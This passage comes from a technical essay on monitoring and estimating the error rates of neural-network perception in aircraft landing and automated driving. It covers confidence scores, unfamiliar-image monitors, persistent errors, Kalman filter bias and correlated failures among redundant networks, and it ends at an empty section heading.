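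Comparing outputs over time also delays detection. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, warn that a car keeps moving between the start of an error and its detection, and may then be too close to stop. At 70 metres per second, the aircraft travels 70 metres in the one second that ten frames take.

### Reported confidence

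Sensor checks test for broken hardware, so researchers have designed separate checks for networks. No monitor can be given the correct answer during operation, so these checks rely on indirect evidence. Cheng and colleagues list four sources: other sensors, knowledge of the world such as physical laws, consistency over time, and the network's own internal activity. The easiest evidence to obtain is the confidence score that many networks already produce.

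A classifier first calculates a raw score v for each class, and then converts these scores to values that add up to 1:

pᵢ = e^(vᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(vⱼ)

The softmax formula converts a classifier's raw scores of 8, 3 and 1 into about 0.99, 0.01 and 0.001. It compares the classes only with one another, so the closest match can score 0.99 even when the true answer is not among them. Cheng and colleagues demonstrated this by giving 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network that recognises handwritten digits. The network assigned about 4,000 of them to a digit with a score of at least 0.95.

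One remedy is to divide every raw score by a constant before the conversion. With a constant of 3, the 0.99 above becomes 0.78. Cheng and colleagues found that this adjustment, with a cutoff of 0.6, rejected a large share of the clothing images while preserving performance on digits. But a taxiway in clear daylight looks much more like a runway than a shirt looks like a digit, and a network that mistakes the taxiway for a runway may still give it a high score.

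A network that marks corners can be trained to output an expected error for each coordinate. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, these estimates were typically about one pixel and nearly matched the real errors on validation images. Raising them by about 20 percent would have calibrated them fully. The residual check divides each squared residual by the square of the expected error, so estimates that are too small cause false alarms on normal images, and estimates that are too large let real faults pass. The researchers added this check because they expect the estimates to be reliable only on images that the network handles well. On unfamiliar images, the network may output a small expected error for a coordinate that is severely wrong.

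Confidence scores are least useful to a monitor when the network misses an object, because the network assigns scores only to objects it detects.

### Unfamiliar images

A monitor can also check whether the image resembles those used in training. The simplest monitors measure properties such as brightness and contrast before the image reaches the network. Others examine activity inside the network. Cheng and colleagues describe a method that records which neurons in a layer are on for each training image. In operation, it raises an alarm if the new image's pattern differs from every recorded one in more than a chosen number of neurons, which can be zero.

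These monitors detect unfamiliar images, which is not quite the same as detecting wrong outputs. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, stress that unfamiliar images can be safe and familiar ones dangerous. For example, a network may handle an unusual sunset well but fail on an ordinary scene at noon. They recommend judging a monitor by the wrong outputs it catches, whatever caused them.

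In the landing example, a brightness check has a fair chance of detecting the low sun if few of the training images were like it. The taxiway appears in an ordinary daylight picture, so the check would probably pass it. The truck covers so few pixels that it hardly affects the average brightness. Cima and colleagues suggest measuring brightness and contrast separately in different parts of the image, which could show where the network is likely to miss something. This also has limits, because an object can be as small as the helicopter in one of their pictures, which covers a single pixel out of 12 million.

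Ferreira and colleagues found the published evidence too inconsistent to show which monitoring methods work best. Researchers evaluate them in different ways and report conflicting results. In one earlier comparison, several methods performed poorly even though the papers introducing them had reported good results.

### Three monitors on a landing network

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested several kinds of monitor together on runway detection. They trained a small, fast detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways from LARD, the predecessor of LARD 2.0, and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. No runway appeared in both sets because images of the same runway are so similar that a random split would overstate the detector's performance. The calibration result above came from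 a random split, so it may be somewhat optimistic.

Each image passed through three monitors in turn:

1. **Flight conditions.** Using the position and orientation recorded with each image, as GPS and inertial sensors might supply them in flight, this monitor rejects images taken outside a defined approach cone. For example, the aircraft must be within 3 nautical miles, no more than 4 degrees to either side and banked by no more than 10 degrees.
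2. **Image properties.** This monitor measures brightness, colour saturation, the variety of pixel values and the amount of edges. It rejects an image if any of the four is extreme compared with the training images.
3. **Internal values.** For correct detections in training, the researchers recorded the values in the network's last layer before the output, grouped them and drew a box around each group. The monitor rejects a detection whose values fall outside all the boxes.

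An output counted as wrong if the network missed the runway or reported a false one. The detected box had to overlap the true one by at least 0.7, which is stricter than the usual 0.5. The results are percentages of all test images:

| Monitor | Wrong outputs caught | Wrong outputs left | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Flight conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
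| Image properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Internal values | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

The three monitors together caught nearly half the errors, and each caught mostly different ones, but they rejected 40.8 percent of all images. The errors they caught made up 9.7 percent of all images, compared with 8.2 percent if the same number of images had been rejected at random. Among the images they accepted, 17.7 percent were still wrong, down from 20.2 percent with no monitor. The monitor of internal values caught the most errors relative to the number of images it rejected. It rejected 10.6 percent of images and caught about twice as many errors as random rejection would have.

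The comparison is a little unfair to the first monitor, which is meant to reject images from outside the approach cone even if the network gets them right. The researchers chose simple monitors to illustrate the three types, but they still conclude that the monitors reject too many correct outputs to be used in a safety-critical system. Each test image contained one runway and the network's only task was to find it, so the experiment doesn't cover obstacles like the truck.

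### Monitors for missed objects

Research on road vehicles is more relevant to the truck. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) monitored a network that detects road users in data from a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. They counted a frame as an error if the network missed any road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. This happened in 918 of 6,019 test frames.

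The monitor summarises the activity in the network's early layers with a few statistics, such as the average and the maximum, and a second small network takes the summaries from four successive frames as input. Given one frame with a miss and one without, it ranked the frame with the miss as more suspicious 70.4 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With only one frame as input, the figure was 68.6 percent. Confidence scores did worse than guessing, at 43.6 percent, probably because misses happen in crowded scenes, where the network also finds many easy objects and scores them highly.

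A monitor's designers can choose how readily it raises an alarm. Set to catch 95 percent of the frames with a miss, this one would also flag 75.9 percent of the good frames. Set to catch half, it would flag 23.9 percent of the good frames, and roughly three out of four alarms would still be false. That is too many false alarms for a car to brake, or an aircraft to abandon its landing, at every one. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as an extra signal that takes little computation, and don't suggest relying on it alone.

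Monitors may struggle partly because of what researchers train them to predict. *LFA* (2026) points out that earlier monitors for camera networks learned to predict an average score for the whole frame, which can hide a single missed object. It trains the monitor on the misses themselves, as Yatbaz and colleagues do. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) uses a foundation model, a large network trained on very broad data, to try to catch cases where the detector misses a person but its internal activity looks normal. The foundation model gives the monitor some outside knowledge, but it is also a learned component with errors of its own.

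### Comparing modules

Most of these monitors examine one network at a time. In an earlier paper, *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) instead compared the outputs of different modules, without looking inside them, to detect faults and identify the module responsible. Their definition of a fault includes a wrong answer from a network that is running correctly.

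For example, suppose a car has a camera detector, a lidar detector and a fusion module that combines the two. The camera detector reports a clear road, while the lidar detector and the fusion module report a truck. Three tests compare the outputs in pairs:

1. Camera and lidar disagree.
2. Camera and fusion disagree.
3. Lidar and fusion agree.

One of Antonante and colleagues' methods looks for the smallest set of faults that explains the results. Here a single fault in the camera detector is enough, while the other explanation requires the lidar detector and the fusion module to be wrong in the same way. But if the fusion module had used the camera's result and dropped the truck, the method would have identified the lidar detector as faulty, even though it was the only module that was right. Like voting, the method can give the wrong answer when one module repeats another's mistake. Antonante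 and colleagues also developed versions that use probabilities or learn from examples.

They could prove how many simultaneous faults a given set of tests can identify, using a theory developed for computers whose processors test one another. They then ran the monitors on Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, in a driving simulator. Some of the monitors were more accurate than standard methods. In realistic scenarios they gave enough warning to stop the car before an accident, and they typically ran in less than five milliseconds.

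Of the methods described here, this one has the best chance of catching the truck, because a second sensor could detect what the camera network missed. That sensor would have to be able to detect objects on the runway while the aircraft is on approach.

### Camera faults behind a normal output

A real sensor fault can also reach the monitor as a plausible output. If the landing camera freezes on one frame, the corner network's outputs become identical, and a freeze test on them would work even better than on a vane. But the aircraft may pass the corners through a filter that predicts the aircraft's motion between frames. The filtered position keeps moving, at least for a while, so a freeze test placed after the filter would miss the fault. The freeze is even harder to detect from the obstacle network's output. If the frozen frame shows a clear runway, the obstacle list stays empty even when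 a truck drives onto the runway.

The remedy is to test the camera's picture before the network reduces it to a few numbers. Two successive live frames are practically never identical because of camera noise, so a simple comparison would reveal the freeze. The test should also run before any software adjusts the picture. Cima and colleagues point out that software can brighten a very dark image to a standard level, but the result may still lack information that a properly exposed image would contain. A brightness check after that step would pass such an image.

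Dario and colleagues' second experiment shows how much the position of the check matters. They damaged the test images in five ways, some of which resemble camera faults. These are the results at medium strength, again as percentages of all images:

| Damage | Wrong outputs with no monitor | Left by the image-property monitor | Left by the internal-value monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 60.0 | 0 | 56.3 |
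| Out-of-focus blur | 42.1 | 0 | 32.7 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 38.6 | 32.7 | 32.6 |

The image-property monitor caught every error caused by noise or poor focus because it rejected every affected image. That is acceptable when a camera has failed, since it needs repair anyway. The monitor inside the network, which had been the most efficient on clean images, missed most of the errors. Both monitors usually missed errors caused by frosted-glass blur, perhaps the closest of the three to a dirty lens.

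Movement can reveal dirt that a single image doesn't, because a smudge stays in the same place in the picture while the runway grows and shifts around it. Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025) use a test of this kind in *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*. It counts image features that stay still between frames. They simulated a spacecraft that navigates around an asteroid by camera, and combined six such tests to distinguish a damaged camera from rapid motion and from a view with too little visible detail, both of which can cause errors while the camera is working. The same fault gives different test results in different views, so a fixed threshold can cause false alarms. They therefore simulated how the tests would respond to each cause from the spacecraft's current position.

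Every method in the comparison identified severe faults within 0.4 seconds. For mild faults, only one method identified the cause in all three test cases, and it did so by turning the spacecraft to get more informative views. An aircraft close to the runway has little room to turn like this. The crew can abandon the landing without knowing the cause, but the mechanics need to know afterwards whether the camera was at fault.

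## Does an average error rate hold from frame to frame and place to place?

Monitors catch only some of a network's errors, so an aircraft maker also has to show that errors are rare. The usual evidence is an average, such as the share of test images in which the network misses a sign. An average is enough for a safety calculation only if the errors are spread fairly evenly over time and over the places where the aircraft operates. Pai's example of a No Entry sign detector shows how much the calculation depends on that even spread.

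### Twelve images of one sign

The software collects the network's results for 12 successive images and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of them, consecutive or not. It therefore overlooks a sign only if the network misses it in seven or more images. Pai allows the network to miss the sign in 10 percent of images and the whole system to overlook two signs in 10,000.

To connect these two figures, Pai treats each image as a separate trial with the same chance p of a miss. The chance of exactly i misses in 12 images is then given by the binomial formula:

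P(i misses) = C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images are the misses. With p = 0.1:

1. Seven misses can fall in 792 different ways, so their chance is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ = 0.0000468.
2. Eight misses can fall in 495 ways, which gives 495 × 0.1⁸ × 0.9⁴ = 0.0000032.
3. Nine, ten, eleven and twelve misses together add 0.0000002.
4. The sum is 0.0000502, or about 5 overlooked signs in 100,000.

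That is a quarter of what the target allows, even though the network misses one image in ten.

Now suppose that the signs are not all alike. Two in every 100 are hard to see, perhaps because the paint has faded, and the network misses them in 90 percent of images. If the average is still 10 percent, the miss rate q for the other 98 signs must satisfy 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × q = 0.1, so q is about 0.084. The same formula then applies to each group separately:

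| Signs | Share of all signs | Images missed | Chance of seven or more misses | Share × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 8.4% | 0.000016 | 0.00002 |
| Hard | 2% | 90% | 0.9995 | 0.01999 |
| All | 100% | 10% | | 0.0200 |

The system now misses about 2 signs in 100, a hundred times the target. It misses nearly every hard sign, so its failure rate is almost exactly the share of signs that are hard. It would meet the target only if no more than about 15 signs in 100,000 were hard. Relaxing the rule so that a single detection in 12 images confirms a sign would not help enough. The system would still miss 28 percent of hard signs, which would put its overall miss rate at 28 times the target, and it would raise more false alarms.

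A test with one image per sign can't show whether the network's errors are concentrated on hard signs. If developers tested one image of each of 26,393 signs, the sample size that Pai derives, they would expect about 2,640 misses in either case. With two images of each sign, they could tell the difference. The network would miss both images for 1 percent of signs if its errors were independent, and for 2.3 percent if they were concentrated on the hard signs.

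### Setting a requirement and checking it

The 12 images can't be independent, as Pai concedes, because they come so close together. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, and the system has to detect the sign from at most 85 metres away. The pilot's reaction and the braking take up about 66 of those metres. That leaves little more than a second for all 12 images, and the paint and the light hardly change in that time.

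Pai first replies that requirements based on random errors are strict enough, because random errors lie between the best case, a network that always finds the sign, and the worst, a network that never does. The example with hard signs contradicts this, because that network exactly meets the limit of 10 percent per image and still exceeds the target a hundredfold.

The second part of the reply is stronger. Independence is assumed only to set the requirements, and developers must still test the finished system on realistic sequences. One requirement is the target itself, at most two overlooked signs in 10,000, and the network with hard signs would fail to meet it. The reply therefore holds, but most of the evidence must come from the test on sequences, which is much larger. Twelve images of one sign count as one encounter, so the roughly 34,500 error-free trials needed to support the target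 must be separate encounters. The per-image limit is still useful as a design goal, because a network that can't meet it probably won't meet the target either.

Pai also assumes the chance of a miss is the same for all 12 images, but in practice it changes as the aircraft gets closer. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports road tests in which a person partly hid a stop sign. At 10 miles per hour, the network's confidence was high at first and then dropped, leaving the car in an unsafe situation. Variation within one approach does not invalidate Pai's calculation, provided the misses are independent. For example, if the network missed 20 percent of the first six images and none of the last six, the average would be 10 percent and seven misses would be impossible. The calculation is wrong when the miss rate differs from one sign to the next.

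*The missing link* (2021), an older proposal for road vehicles, starts from a dangerous sequence of errors, such as repeated position errors that give a wrong speed for an oncoming car just before a left turn. It requires developers to supply a formula that gives an upper limit on the probability of that sequence, based on the probabilities of errors in single frames. The formula may differ between driving conditions. Pai's binomial formula would be one such formula, valid only where the errors are independent.

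### Isolated and persistent errors

Cima and colleagues distinguish isolated errors from weak regions of inputs. After an error in a weak region, the next frame is more likely than average to go wrong too, while an isolated error does not make an error on the next frame any more likely.

In the sign example, if errors are independent, the chance of a miss is 10 percent regardless of the previous image. If some signs are hard to detect, the chance is 23 percent after one miss and 87 percent after three in a row, because by then the sign is almost certainly a hard one.

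Software that tracks objects between frames handles isolated errors well but persistent ones badly. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracker keeps track of the vehicle through eight missed frames and loses it at the ninth, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the network missed the vehicle in 10 percent of frames, each independently, the chance of 14 misses in a row would be one in 100 trillion. For a vehicle that the network misses in 90 percent of frames, the chance is 23 percent.

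A network that processes each image separately, like the one designed by Cima and colleagues, has no memory through which a mistake on one frame could cause a mistake on the next. Some newer systems have one, including SAM 3, which follows an object through a video by comparing each new frame with stored descriptions of the object. Some of those descriptions come from its own earlier outputs. *Evidence-Driven Failure Diagnosis and Recovery for Video Object Segmentation* (Bundele, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) shows SAM 3 switching to a look-alike when the target leaves the picture and staying with it after the target returns. Because the look-alike is now in the memory, later frames match it well and the model's confidence can stay high. The researchers added a detector that also compares the current object with the original one and collects evidence over several frames, and it found 86 percent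 of lasting failures on one video collection. A wrong correction would also enter the memory, so the system makes a change only when it is sufficiently confident.

### How long real errors last

Simulations of automated driving often describe missed detections with two probabilities. In each frame, the network loses an object it had detected with probability a, and finds an object it had missed with probability b. Over many frames, the share of missed frames is a / (a + b), and an average run of misses lasts 1/b frames. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, misses are independent from frame to frame, they make up 10 percent of frames, and an average run lasts about 1.1 frames. With a = 0.01 and b = 0.09, the share is still 10 percent, but an average run lasts about 11 frames.

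Under the 12-image rule, the network with the longer runs of misses would overlook about 8 signs in 100, about 400 times the target. This happens because the runs last about as long as the system has to detect a sign, even though no sign is especially hard in this version.

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) varied the average miss rate and the average duration of misses separately in a simulator, with durations of up to 10 seconds. *PEM* (2023) fitted a similar model to recorded drives, with different values for different conditions, such as how much of the object is hidden. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a continuous-time version to design a cruise control that remains stable despite gaps in detection. Such models can represent how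 long misses persist, but that persistence still has to be measured.

Direct measurements are scarce. The closest recent figures come from Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, who estimate how often an automated car would have an accident. In their model, a car that has overlooked a braking hazard leaves that state at a fixed rate, either by detecting the hazard late or by crashing. The rates imply these average durations:

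| Driving situation | Rate per hour | Average time overlooked |
|---|---|---|
| Between intersections, fast | 4,500 | 0.8 seconds |
| Between intersections, slow | 2,250 | 1.6 seconds |
| At an intersection, fast | 2,250 | 1.6 seconds |
| At an intersection, slow | 1,225 | 2.9 seconds |

At ten images a second, these times correspond to runs of 8 to 29 images, far longer than the 1.1 images that independent errors would give. The rates are inputs to the model, derived from the group's earlier work, and don't describe any particular car on sale.

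Two other results are consistent with errors that last a second or more. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) found that a system's roadworks alerts were early or late by 2.7 seconds on average. The median was 1.3 seconds, so a few errors lasted much longer than the rest. The average error was 4.7 seconds for the moment of entering the work zone, partly because it is unclear where a work zone begins, which human annotators also find hard to judge.

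The other result is indirect. Yatbaz and colleagues also tested whether their lidar monitor could predict misses. Given one frame with a miss and one without, a version of the monitor ranked the pair correctly 69.2 percent of the time for the current frame, 68.7 percent for 1.5 seconds later and 66.8 percent for 2.5 seconds later. The monitor may be detecting difficult scenes in advance, but the researchers note that persistent errors may also contribute. If a miss usually lasts several seconds, a monitor that detects it now will also appear to predict it in later frames.

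Developers could settle the question by publishing the lengths of runs of errors along with average error rates. *Following the Flow* (2026), on small-object detection, reports a similar measure, the longest run of misses for each object as a share of the object's time in view.

### How a filter settles on a wrong position

Persistent errors do a different kind of damage when the network's output is a position. The Kalman filter weights each measurement by K = P / (P + R), from the error variances of its own estimate (P) and of the measurement (R). After each measurement, it also reduces P:

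new P = (1 − K) · P

The reduction depends only on P and R. It is the same whether the measurement was right or wrong.

For example, an aircraft is on the runway centreline, so its true sideways position is 0. Glare shifts every position the network reports by 3 metres. The engineers have set R to 4, which corresponds to a typical error of 2 metres. The filter starts with an estimate of 0 and a typical error of 4 metres, so P is 16. The aircraft does not move sideways and there are no gusts, which keeps the arithmetic short.

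1. On the first frame, K = 16 / (16 + 4) = 0.8. The estimate moves to 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 metres, and P falls to 0.2 × 16 = 3.2.
2. On the second frame, K = 3.2 / 7.2 = 0.44. The estimate moves to 2.67 metres, and P falls to 1.78.
3. Later frames continue in the same way.

| Frames | Estimate | Typical error according to the filter (√P) | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 4.0 m | 0 m |
| 1 | 2.40 m | 1.8 m | 2.40 m |
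| 5 | 2.86 m | 0.87 m | 2.86 m |
| 25 | 2.97 m | 0.40 m | 2.97 m |
| 100 | 2.99 m | 0.20 m | 2.99 m |

After 100 frames, or ten seconds, the estimate is wrong by 15 times the error the filter calculates. A correct GPS reading now has little effect. If GPS reads 0 with a typical error of 1 metre, K is only 0.04, and the estimate moves from 2.99 to 2.88 metres. A more precise landing aid, with a typical error of half a metre, might have even less effect, because its reading would differ from the estimate by more than five times the expected amount and a filter that discards outliers would reject it as faulty.

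Real filters add some variance to P at every step to allow for gusts and other disturbances. If they added 0.01 per frame here, the calculated error would level off at 0.44 metres, but the estimate would still settle 3 metres from the truth.

*From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) warns that if the network understates its errors, the filter in a landing system like this one gives unreliable camera positions too much weight. *Observation Quality in DSM-Assisted Aerial Localization* (2026), on finding an aircraft's position from aerial images, says that the stated uncertainty must cover persistent bias as well as scatter. In the example, that would mean increasing R from 4 to 4 + 3² = 13. That value is correct for a single frame, but the filter would still treat the 100 frames as independent, and its calculated error would fall to 0.36 metres. Engineers would also have to tell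 the filter that the errors are correlated, or have it estimate the offset as another unknown. The second option works only if some other instrument measures the position without the same offset.

Before choosing a repair, developers need to know whether their errors cancel out over time or persist. *Observation Quality* proposes averaging the errors within a short window and then squaring the result. Errors of +2, −2, +2 and −2 metres then score 0, while four errors of +2 metres score 4. The ordinary average squared error is 4 in both cases. The measure could not be applied to the paper's own tests because they had no time order.

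A Kalman filter also loses accuracy when errors are correlated but have no fixed offset. *On the Generalization Properties of Selective State-Space Models for Filtering Tasks* (2026) simulated noise in which each value was the scaled sum of 15 successive random numbers, so neighbouring values shared most of those numbers. Two learned models could use this correlation and had smaller errors than the standard Kalman filter, which could not. Using such a model would add a second learned component to the system, which engineers would also have to verify.

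### Other weather, places and seasons

An average can also mislead when no single error lasts long. Suppose the sign-reading network misses 5 percent of images in a dry summer and 15 percent in a wet winter, the misses are independent within each season, and the aircraft passes equally many signs in both. The yearly average is 10 percent, which meets Pai's limit. But the system overlooks about 5 signs in 10 million in summer and 6.7 in 10,000 in winter. Over the year that is 3.4 in 10,000, well above the target of 2 in 10,000.

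Most failures occur in winter because the system fails only after seven misses, so its failure rate rises much faster than its miss rate. If moving to a foggier airport raised the miss rate from 10 to 20 percent of images, the system would overlook 39 signs in 10,000, nearly 80 times as many as before. A developer who tracked only the per-image score might consider the change moderate.

Sensor failure rates also change, but for a different reason. A vane's bearing wears and its electronics age, so its failure rate rises with the hours it has flown. Each vane wears at its own pace. Engineers can plot failures against age and replace the part before the rate gets too high.

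A network with fixed coefficients doesn't wear out, but its error rate changes when the scene in front of the camera changes, for example when the aircraft flies to a new airport, snow falls or an airport repaints its signs. This can happen within minutes and reverse just as quickly, and replacing the computer does not bring back the old rate. Flight hours are therefore a poor measure of the risk, and a good record over 100,000 hours is little evidence about a condition that never occurred in them. A good record in a given condition keeps its value until the developers retrain the network, whereas a vane's record loses value as the vane ages. Age can still affect the network's input, because a camera lens may slowly cloud.

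Errors can differ between places in a very repeatable way. *PASS* (2026) simulated precision approaches to several airports and fed the images and motion data to two programs that estimate the aircraft's position. When it repeated a condition three times, the errors followed nearly the same course each time, but they grew at markedly different rates at different airports. Repeating an approach at one airport would therefore have revealed little about the errors at another. Position estimators of this type can also consist of conventional code, so this behaviour isn't limited to learned components.

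Service records could correct a misleading test, but *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that operators rarely record exposure. Ten overlooked signs in a year can't be turned into a rate unless someone has counted the signs the aircraft passed, and the weather matters as well. The paper recommends statistical tests for change as the data arrive, and agreed events that trigger a new validation. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, also update the risk estimate during operation. Their system measures how far current inputs differ from the training data and passes the result to a probabilistic model of the whole vehicle. It can't respond when the network misreads an image that resembles the training data.

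### Estimates for each situation

If failures share an identifiable cause, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) advises splitting the data by that cause and estimating a separate rate for each part. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, turn this into a method. They divide the operating domain into situations, such as each combination of weather and time of day, and keep a count of successes and failures for each. The estimated success rate in a situation is

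E = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

where r is the number of successes and s the number of failures. The added 1 and 2 represent a starting assumption of 50 percent, which matters less and less as data accumulate. To get an overall figure, the method weights each situation by how often it occurs.

During operation, the system may be unable to determine for certain which situation it is in. If it estimates an 80 percent chance of rain when a failure occurs, it adds 0.8 to the failure count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather.

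Herd and colleagues tried the method on a detector trained on 70,000 road images. These are the results for people in the validation images:

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

The average error rate is a good estimate for clear days but a very bad one for fog at dawn or dusk. The 22 cases of such fog make up less than 0.1% of the data, so the detector could have missed all of them without visibly changing the average.

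This situation has only 22 cases, and Herd and colleagues treat it mainly as one that needs more data. But if the cases are independent, the true share probably lies between about 10 and 44 percent, and even the upper figure is far below 65 percent. That is enough reason to keep the system out of such fog while someone collects more images. The cases' independence is doubtful, though, because several of the 22 people may appear in the same photograph.

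With even less data, the estimate depends mostly on the starting assumption. The images contained only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. A simple count would give a success rate of 0 percent, while the method estimates 33 percent and marks that figure as highly uncertain. Both numbers are nearly useless for a safety case, but the marked uncertainty at least shows an engineer where to test next.

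Labels can also be wrong. Herd and colleagues deliberately labeled some clear-day results as fog at dawn. The estimate for fog rose quickly, because even a few easy cases outweigh 22 hard ones. A system that often confuses fog and clear weather would gradually lose the advantage of separate estimates.

The number of situations is a more basic limit. Ten conditions with three values each give 59,049 combinations, most of which would contain little or no data. If the situations are fewer and broader, an average can again hide differences within each one, though on a smaller scale. Herd and colleagues mention people in dark clothing at night, whom a detector might miss repeatedly while its average for night looks acceptable. The method also gives old results as much weight as new ones, so it would be slow to show a change, and it has no entry for a condition that nobody has listed.

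Estimating the sign system's error rate separately for each situation would show the difference between summer and winter, but it would identify the hard-to-recognize signs only if someone had made faded paint a category. Herd and colleagues count each person in each photograph as a separate trial, so their figures can't show how long a detector keeps missing the same person. A maker of the sign system would also need to know how long errors on the same sign last, because twelve images of one sign take only about a second.

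## Do separate units make separate mistakes?

A manufacturer whose network misses too many signs or runways could install three networks and have them vote, as aircraft already do with vanes and pressure probes. Paul and colleagues describe a hypothetical runway system that works roughly this way. Voting makes errors hundreds of times rarer if the units fail independently, but it doesn't reduce errors at all if they always fail together.

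### The arithmetic of three units

Suppose three units each give a wrong value in one case out of 1,000, and the vote goes wrong whenever at least two of them are wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that two particular units are both wrong in the same case is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Three units form three pairs, so the vote goes wrong in about three cases out of a million.

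Now suppose a tenth of each unit's failures have a cause that affects all three at once. The vote then fails in 100 cases per million because of these shared failures, and in about 2 more because of the remaining ones. Three copies of one network that receive the same image are wrong in the same cases, so the vote fails as often as a single unit.

| How the units fail | Wrong votes per million cases | Improvement over one unit |
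|---|---|---|
| Independently | 3 | More than 300 times |
| A tenth of failures shared | 102 | About 10 times |
| Always together | 1,000 | None |

In the middle row, a fourth or fifth unit would hardly help, because nearly all the wrong votes come from shared causes. Three independent units could meet a target of one wrong vote in a billion cases if each failed once in about 55,000, but if a tenth of failures were shared, each could fail only once in 100 million.

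The count is a little pessimistic for a measured quantity such as an angle. If one unit reads too high and another too low, the median is the correct reading from the third. Errors that share a cause are less likely to cancel out this way.

### Why separately trained networks fail together

Nobody would expect three copies of a network to disagree, so the maker might have three teams train three different networks. Their errors can still coincide, because some images are hard for all of them. Let θ(x) be the chance that a network trained for the task gets image x wrong. Two separately trained networks both get it wrong with probability θ(x)², and over all images this gives

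P(both wrong) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every image is equally hard. Otherwise the two networks fail on the same image more often than they would if their failures were independent.

For example, suppose one image in 100 is hard, and each network gets a tenth of the hard images wrong and all the others right. Each network fails on one image in 1,000, as before. But a given pair of networks fails together on 0.01 × 0.1², or one image in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate for independent errors. A majority vote of three networks is wrong on 2.8 images in 10,000.

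If hard images are rarer but networks get them wrong more often, voting can give no benefit. Suppose one image in 500 is hard and each network has a 50% chance of getting it wrong. A single network and a majority vote of three then both fail on one image in 1,000. If the chance of error on a hard image is above 50%, the vote fails more often than a single network.

Software engineers faced this problem long before they used neural networks. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) describes N-version programming, a proposal to have separate teams write the same program so that their mistakes would rarely coincide. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in the 1980s and found that separately written versions can fail together.

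### The 2021 experiments

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured how strongly the errors of vision networks coincide. Their measure is the correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 if two networks fail on exactly the same images. If each network fails with a small probability p, both fail with probability

P(both wrong) ≈ ρp + p²

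If two networks each fail in one case in a thousand, and their failures are independent, they fail together in one case in a million. A correlation of 0.01 between their failures raises this to 11 in a million, and a correlation of 0.6 raises it to about 600 in a million.

The researchers trained pairs of small networks on handwritten letters and on small colour pictures of animals and machines. They varied whether the two networks shared training images, structure and the method of choosing initial coefficients. They repeated every combination ten times.

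| Training images | Correlation, letters | Correlation, colour pictures |
|---|---|---|
| The same for both networks | 0.71 | 0.73 to 0.74 |
| Separate for each network | 0.57 to 0.58 | 0.65 to 0.66 |

Changing the networks' structure or initial coefficients made almost no difference to how much their errors overlapped. Training them on separate images helped somewhat, but the errors were still far from independent. Each network trained this way misread about 10 percent of the letters. If their errors were independent, two networks would both misread about 1 percent of the letters, but a correlation of 0.58 implies about 6.5 percent.

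Committees of five networks did little better. Each network read about 91 percent of the letters correctly, and at least three of the five were right on 92 percent. If their errors had been independent, a majority would have been right on more than 99 percent.

Gottschalk and colleagues then tried to reduce the correlation by penalising a network during training for giving the same wrong answer as its partner. A mild penalty lowered the correlation to about 0.5 and improved the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point. A severe penalty pushed the correlation below 0.3, but mainly because the networks made more mistakes, with their average accuracy falling from 91 to 72 percent.

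Giving the networks different views worked better. In the last experiment, five networks saw the same three-dimensional digit from five angles, and the average correlation was about 0.25. A majority was right on 82 percent of digits, compared with about 75 percent for a typical single network and 90 percent for five independent ones.

These were tiny networks and thumbnail images, so the exact figures are weak evidence about a landing system, but the argument about testing carries over better. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated that developers would need at least 1.5 trillion labelled images to show directly that a car's perception is much safer than a human driver. Using two independent networks and testing each separately would reduce this to about 52 million, but if their errors had a correlation of 0.01, the number would rise to 37 billion.

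Developers would also have to prove that the correlation is low. For two networks to give the full benefit of redundancy, the correlation between their errors must be about as small as the error rate of a single network. The researchers calculate that proving this takes about as many images as testing the whole system directly. Developers who use redundant networks therefore still need the large test, unless they have some other reason to believe the errors are independent.

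### Newer measurements on vision models

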